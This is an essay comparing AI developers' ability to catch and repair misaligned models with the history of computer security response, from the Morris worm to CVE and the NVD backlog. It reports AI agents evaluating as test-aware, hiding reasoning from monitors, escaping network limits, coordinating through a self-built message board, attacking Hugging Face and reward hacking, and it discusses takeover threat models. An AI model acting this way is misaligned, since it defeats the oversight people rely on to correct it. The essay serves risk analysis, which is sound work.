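Anthropic's plan in the "Bumpers" essay is essentially this loop. Researchers would test each model in many largely independent ways, return to an earlier stage of training if they found a warning sign, and try again using what they had learned. "Bumpers" concedes that they probably won't understand alignment well enough in time to predict which attempts will succeed, but concludes that "we'll be able to muddle through". Of the AI company statements covered here, it makes the most direct case for the iterative view.

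It also acknowledges a weakness in the method. Each round of correction favours models that pass the tests, whether because they are aligned or because they have become better at evading the tests, so *d* in the formula falls as the loop repeats. With about half a dozen excellent and varied tests, developers could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening the tests much, but with two or three, a handful of repetitions might be too many. The plan covers systems of roughly human ability, and Anthropic expects the plan's assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people.

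Flaws are harder to notice in a model that can recognise a test. A database server behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it, but GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, as Transformer reported from OpenAI's safety documentation, so it may behave well only to pass. Astra is also harder to monitor than earlier models and can keep incriminating information out of the reasoning that its developers see. OpenAI's result of zero percent is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that thinks its target is fake might attack it more freely.

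### How long failures went unseen

Computer security has a mixed record of noticing attacks in time. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid a back door in updates to network-management software from SolarWinds, an American company. Customers installed the updates, as good practice requires, so the attack reached them through the same system that delivers repairs. Nobody exposed the operation for about nine months, until the security firm FireEye investigated a breach of its own network.

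Whoever planted the xz back door had spent more than two years winning the trust of the project's volunteer maintainer. The back door did much less damage than it could have because Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, investigated in March 2024 why logging in to a computer was taking half a second longer than it should. He might not have looked if the malicious code had run a little faster.

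AI developers ought to do better than this, because they run the models themselves and can record everything the models do, but in 2026 they often failed to check the records. Anthropic found break-ins from April only when it searched its records in July. By late September OpenAI had disclosed that an experimental model had accessed an Australian health system database, and Rai reports that the company expected its review might find more incidents.

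In July, OpenAI took days to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it noticed a later failure much faster. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI expects staff to deal with its most serious alerts within 30 minutes, though this alert may not have been one of them.

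The escape came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run under new security requirements. The company then paused training of its most capable models, and Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI had recently resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. If the disconnection holds, this is closer to removing a whole class of failure than to blocking one route, but the July agents had also been working in a test that was supposed to be offline.

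In each of these cases, somebody could notice the failure because the agent did something. An agent that contacts an outside chatbot, for example, creates network traffic that a monitor can recognise. A model that has a harmful tendency but is waiting for a better opportunity may not create any traffic to notice.

### When a failure is final

Repair also requires the means of repair to survive the failure. Maersk could rebuild after NotPetya because one copy of its database happened to be offline. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, NASA's Mars lander. It was designed to accept software updates by radio, since nobody could go there to fix it. In November 1982, engineers sent an update meant to make its ageing battery last longer. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the probe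 could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

Yudkowsky argues that the radio link made the probe easier to repair, but the probe was still out of reach. For an AI system, the equivalents of the antenna are monitoring, tests and the developers' ability to retrain the model or switch it off. As long as these keep working, developers can repair errors elsewhere in the system.

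Yudkowsky adds that earlier practice may not be enough. NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel vapour leaked and built up during eleven months of weightless flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience of earlier probes, but it had no way to reproduce those months on Earth. He thinks the step from an AI that can't kill everyone to one that can is much larger than the step NASA faced, and that an AI that reasons well will also know whether it can. Lending someone ten dollars tells you little about whether to trust them with a billion, because they can tell that ten dollars isn't worth stealing.

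He claims only that experiments on weaker systems probably won't teach people enough, not that they are useless. France had many chances to learn from its mistakes in battle in 1940, and it still lost the war. Similarly, a developer may recover from hundreds of small failures but get no second chance after the large one.

The examples show that practice can fall short, but not how far it will fall short for AI. NASA had never landed anything on Mars before Viking 1, which landed successfully and worked for six years before engineers lost it. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay. He agrees that failure will be irrecoverable at some attempts, but thinks that work with weaker AI can substantially reduce the chance of failure at each. If there were ten such attempts with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each, the total risk would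 be about 18 percent. Preparation that halved the chance each time would reduce the total to about 10 percent. Marks and Yudkowsky disagree about the size of that effect, and neither has measured it.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an attempt becomes worrying when failure is both final and reasonably likely, so calling something a “first critical try” proves little by itself. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if the water contains a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People also sometimes get very difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in situations that are similar enough and less dangerous.

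For AI, he locates the danger at the point where AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, which he calls a *decisive strategic advantage*. Before that point, people are safe because the systems can't succeed. After it, they are safe only if the systems don't try. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage:

| Form | What would end human control | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
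| Unilateral | One AI agent acting alone | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one agent |
| Coordination | A group of agents acting together by agreement | Depending less on AI to restrain AI, and denying agents the means to coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seeking power separately at about the same time | Hard to prevent, because cutting off communication isn't enough |
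| Long-term correlation | Many agents seeking power separately over a longer period | Noticing and correcting each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent the unilateral form and should try to. But the obvious way to restrain one powerful agent is to use other powerful agents, as Barak proposes, and those agents might have the advantage if they cooperated. The July incident is discouraging because hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately built themselves a message board.

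In the long-term form, whether a failure is final depends on how quickly people notice and repair smaller ones. Carlsmith compares two escapes that are days apart with two that are six months apart, where people might have dealt with the first agent before the second got going. OpenAI took nearly ten weeks to understand what its agents had been doing since May, so if a second escape had come a month after the first, the company would still have been unaware of the first. In September, the agent's training run was over in about three hours.

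## How long it took to organise the repair, and how fast AI moves

People can deal with one AI escape before the next one happens only if they have a way to organise the work. Computer security had none at the start. People built its emergency teams, shared lists and deadlines one at a time, usually after something had gone wrong.

### From the first worm to the 90-day deadline

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that infected up to 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet. Communications of the ACM recounts that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, because the worm had crippled the network. No one was responsible for responding to such an attack. For 72 hours two computer scientists at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, passed repairs between universities. They then proposed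 a permanent team, and Carnegie Mellon University set up the first computer emergency response team, or CERT, on 14 November, twelve days after the worm's release.

The General Accounting Office, which audited the federal government for Congress, investigated the worm and published *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* in June 1989. The report found that software makers were sometimes slow to repair flaws, that some sites did not install the repairs they had, and that no one was responsible for security across the internet. The worm had done no permanent damage, but with a few changes it could have done widespread damage.

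That fairly describes what went wrong with Slammer thirteen and a half years later. The government had correctly diagnosed the problem within seven months of the first worm, so ignorance explains little of the delay that followed.

Security specialists also lacked common names for the flaws they were fixing. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, described a 1991 flaw that two security products listed under different names and a CERT advisory covered together with several others. Someone had to read all the descriptions to find out that they included the same flaw. Matching ten databases in pairs takes 45 sets of comparisons, but matching each to a common list takes ten.

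Mann and Christey worked at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does technical work for the US government, and they proposed a plain list of vulnerabilities with no underlying theory. They pointed out that chemists had a list of the elements more than 80 years before Mendeleev published his periodic table. According to the CVE Program's *History*, the list, now called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries. Developers would find it harder to write such a list for AI, because a term like "sycophancy" covers a whole kind of behaviour and is much less specific than a CVE entry.

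Microsoft, the largest software maker, changed its habits later still, in early 2002, a little over thirteen years after the Morris worm. Healey quotes Scott Shapiro's account of how 8,500 employees stopped developing new Windows features while security engineers spent two months teaching staff to design secure software. Healey attributes the change to pressure from companies and policymakers after a series of worms had exploited flaws in Microsoft's products.

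Counting thirteen years from the Morris worm is the harshest way to measure Microsoft's delay. The worm attacked computers running Unix, and few people used Microsoft's products on the internet until the mid-1990s. Microsoft took under three years to respond if the count starts with Melissa, the first outbreak on Healey's list, in March 1999, and about half a year if it starts with Code Red, in July 2001. But any software maker could have read the GAO's findings in 1989.

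Retraining programmers did not fix the software customers already had, and the Slammer worm struck a year later. SoBig and MyDoom, the two most expensive outbreaks on Johansmeyer's list, came after Slammer. Both relied on people opening email attachments, so better programming alone would not have stopped either outbreak.

In October 2003, two months after another worm, Blaster, Microsoft began releasing most of its patches on a fixed day each month so that administrators could plan for them. Payments to people who report flaws, called *bug bounties*, spread more slowly, and no single disaster prompted them. Netscape offered them for its browser in 1995, but Google began only in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013. Software makers had often offered finders little more than the thanks Litchfield received, though finders could sell a flaw to someone else.

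In July 2014, Google announced Project Zero, a team that searches other companies' software for flaws and publishes what it finds after 90 days, whether or not the maker has produced a patch. The 90-day deadline dealt with a problem the GAO had described 25 years earlier.

| Step | Problem it addressed | Time since the Morris worm |
|---|---|---|
| First CERT, November 1988 | Nobody had the job of responding | 12 days |
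| CVE list, September 1999 | The same flaw had several names | 11 years |
| Microsoft's retraining, early 2002 | Worms kept using flaws in its products | 13 years |
| Monthly patches, October 2003 | Administrators could not keep up | 15 years |
| Google's bug bounties, January 2010 | Finders had little reason to tell the maker | 21 years |
| Google's 90-day deadline, July 2014 | Makers left reported flaws unrepaired | 26 years |

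The emergency team formed almost immediately, but the steps that required companies to spend money before an emergency, or to reach agreements with one another, took more than a decade.

Later emergency responses were also quick, and some went further than anyone could have gone for the owners of unpatched SQL Servers in 2003. In 2021 a group linked to China broke into tens of thousands of machines. Within weeks the Justice Department had a court order, which Healey calls unprecedented, letting law enforcement enter the victims' computers and remove the attackers' software.

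### The list and the database in 2026

Nearly every security tool now relies on CVE numbers, but in April 2025 the CVE list almost lost its funding because MITRE's federal contract to run it was about to expire. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the programme, extended the contract at the last minute. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*, the contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension was for 11 months, to March 2026. CISA denied that money had been the problem and said it had resolved a "contract administration issue" before any lapse.

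Some of the programme's board members were not reassured and launched a separate foundation, citing long-standing worries about a global resource tied to a single government sponsor, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA has since promised to keep funding the programme, but ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that even the board cannot see what the new contract contains. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) describes a plan to write the agency's role into law through the annual defence bill.

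The service was never interrupted, so one can call this a successful example of muddling through. But the service still depends on one government, 27 years after it began.

A second institution, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has already had to give up part of its job. It runs the National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. The number of entries reaching them rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, doubling about every two years and eight months. In 2025 they analysed nearly 42,000 entries, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but the backlog still grew.

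In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that its analysts now prioritise flaws that attackers are known to be using, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as browsers and operating systems, and mark the rest "Not Scheduled". Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

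Patching the worst flaws first works only if someone knows which they are, and the database was meant to help people judge this. A niche product can also matter a great deal to the hospital or factory that depends on it.

The number of new CVE entries has since grown faster than experts expected. There were 48,171 in 2025, and Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, a well-known forecaster, predicted 70,135 for 2026. The 2026 count had passed 67,000 by mid-September (Starks 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*) and 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). That is about 260 a day until mid-September and more than 500 a day afterwards. Garrity found no matching rise in attacks in the first half of the year, but people still have to sort the entries.

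CISA's response, published on 23 September, was a plan for a "Quality Era" with better records and governance. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, told Starks that he supported everything in it, along with "the flag, motherhood and apple pie". But he complained that it did not address a growing share of entries that don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form, which automated tools need to tell owners that they are at risk. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) notes that the plan sets no deadlines.

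### Two doublings per patch

METR measures AI progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the horizon at an 80 percent success rate, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

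Organisations take 243 days on average to patch, by Healey's figures. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it doubles twice in that time. If a flaw became public when the best model could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, and writing an exploit would take a skilled person 40 hours, the model would probably fail to write it. By the time the average organisation had installed the patch, new models would complete 48-hour tasks half the time, and the exploit would be within their reach. The doubling matters less for flaws that attackers can already exploit within hours, because unpatched organisations are exposed from the first day.

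The trend can't be extended very far. The thirteen years between the Morris worm and Microsoft's retraining would contain about 40 doublings, which would turn a 16-hour horizon into tasks that take a person more than a billion years. The horizon would stop being meaningful long before that, and METR already calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A longer time horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly well-defined software problems, also doesn't imply a proportionate increase in danger. An attacker who can do four times as much still has to find attacks worth carrying out. Defenders get better models too, and AI could probably do some of the work that has swamped NIST's analysts.

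Optimists can add that people will not have to start from nothing, as they did in 1988. When Anthropic's model began finding thousands of flaws, there were already CVE numbers, disclosure deadlines and people trained to handle reports. These are a real advantage, but the institutions were not well prepared for so many flaws. Healey says defenders have known for a dozen years, since a DARPA contest in automated hacking, that AI would find flaws faster than people could patch them. Mayhem, which won the contest, found nearly 14,000 flaws in a version of Linux, 250 of them new. In 2026, NIST was still trying to develop tools to handle the volume of flaws.

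### What AI failures have prompted

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Both leading companies paused some work that summer anyway. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August it said it had stopped some training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.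 OpenAI paused again after the escape on 20 September.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The investigators from METR and Redwood arrived only after the attack, but evaluators already on the premises might have asked about the agents' message board in May.

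Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) quotes President Trump calling the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

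Binding rules have come mainly from the states. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours of establishing that they happened. California has had a similar law since the start of 2026. Legislators had settled both laws by April, when Mondaq published *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so neither was a response to the summer's attacks. A reporting deadline also depends on the developer noticing the incident, and for the April break-in by Anthropic's models, a 72-hour period would have started about three months late.

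### Quick reactions, short pauses

OpenAI took less than a month to go from discovering its part in the attack to announcing a pause. Microsoft took half a year, even on the most generous count. OpenAI also gave up something valuable when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the middle of a race. Its pauses were brief and voluntary, but so was Microsoft's, which lasted two months and which no law required it to continue. Microsoft's pause mattered because the company kept its new habits afterwards. The equivalent changes at OpenAI are a rule that its most capable models must pass an alignment evaluation before internal use and a decision to train those models offline. It is too early to know whether OpenAI will keep them.

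The case against is that OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, about a ninth of one doubling time. Six days after restarting its largest training run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking ability. It was not obliged to pause and will not be obliged to next time.

Competition is the important difference from 2002. Microsoft had nearly the whole market for desktop operating systems, so it could take 8,500 people off new features with little risk of losing customers. No AI developer has that kind of dominance, and Anthropic's revised policy reflects this by tying pausing to the size of the company's lead. Companies without a lead would have to slow down together, which is Amodei's second step, and by early October nobody had reported an agreement to do so.

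The companies' speed is therefore less encouraging than it looks. Computer security also responded quickly to its first emergency, founding the first CERT within twelve days. The changes that took longer needed rivals to cooperate or a company to spend money on other people's safety, which TJX had little reason to do. The pauses of 2026 are much more like the founding of the first CERT than like those later changes.

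### Whether warning shots teach anything

People who worry about AI call an alarming but survivable failure a *warning shot*. If societies learn from warning shots, it matters less that the internet's repair was slow, because a bad enough scare could speed up the response to AI failures. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against counting on this in *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

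Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could identify the probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, and the pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin that made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares say, its developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong. They compare the developers to alchemists who watched colleagues go mad and didn't know that mercury was the poison.

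They also expect the warnings to be ambiguous, because the damage an AI does will not grow in proportion to its capability. Early escape attempts will be clumsy and easy to explain away, and people will be used to them by the time slightly better ones happen. A disaster big enough to frighten everyone would probably come from a fairly weak system, and people might draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could argue for building better AI for defence.

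Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that shocks make people sensible. Many experts thought the COVID pandemic might have started with a laboratory leak, yet experiments that make viruses more dangerous continued largely as before. The two writers accept that a crisis can help people who are ready for it. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the 11 September attacks to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to prepare in the same way for an AI disaster, and preferably to act before one happens.

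Critics answer that visible failures are now more likely than early writers on AI risk assumed. Models' abilities are uneven, so a system might be excellent at hacking but poor at judging its chances, and act before it could succeed. Developers also replace models every few months, which could give a misaligned one a reason to act early. The July attack fits the first point quite well, since hundreds of agents worked with great skill to get round a check that didn't exist. Critics add that governments seldom regulate hypothetical dangers but can respond to a real incident.

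Yudkowsky and Soares described the reaction to earlier warnings as a "collective shrug", but the reaction to Hugging Face in 2026 was much stronger. Their point about causes has held up better. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without finding out why it behaved worse than its predecessor, though Anthropic did partly trace Claude 3.7's reward hacking to its training. The internet's record suggests that even a good diagnosis may not be enough. The GAO understood the Morris worm about as well as NASA understood the fire, but it had no authority over the companies and universities that would have to act on its findings.

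People also react more strongly to failures that disrupt their own lives. In 2015 a skilled attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In May 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. Within three weeks the US government had imposed its first mandatory cybersecurity rules on pipelines. The Hugging Face attack did not disrupt the public in this way.

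The pipeline rules came quickly partly because officials already had voluntary guidelines for the industry and could require companies to check their own compliance. The White House accord and the promised evaluators might help in the same way after a more frightening AI failure, if governments were still able to respond.
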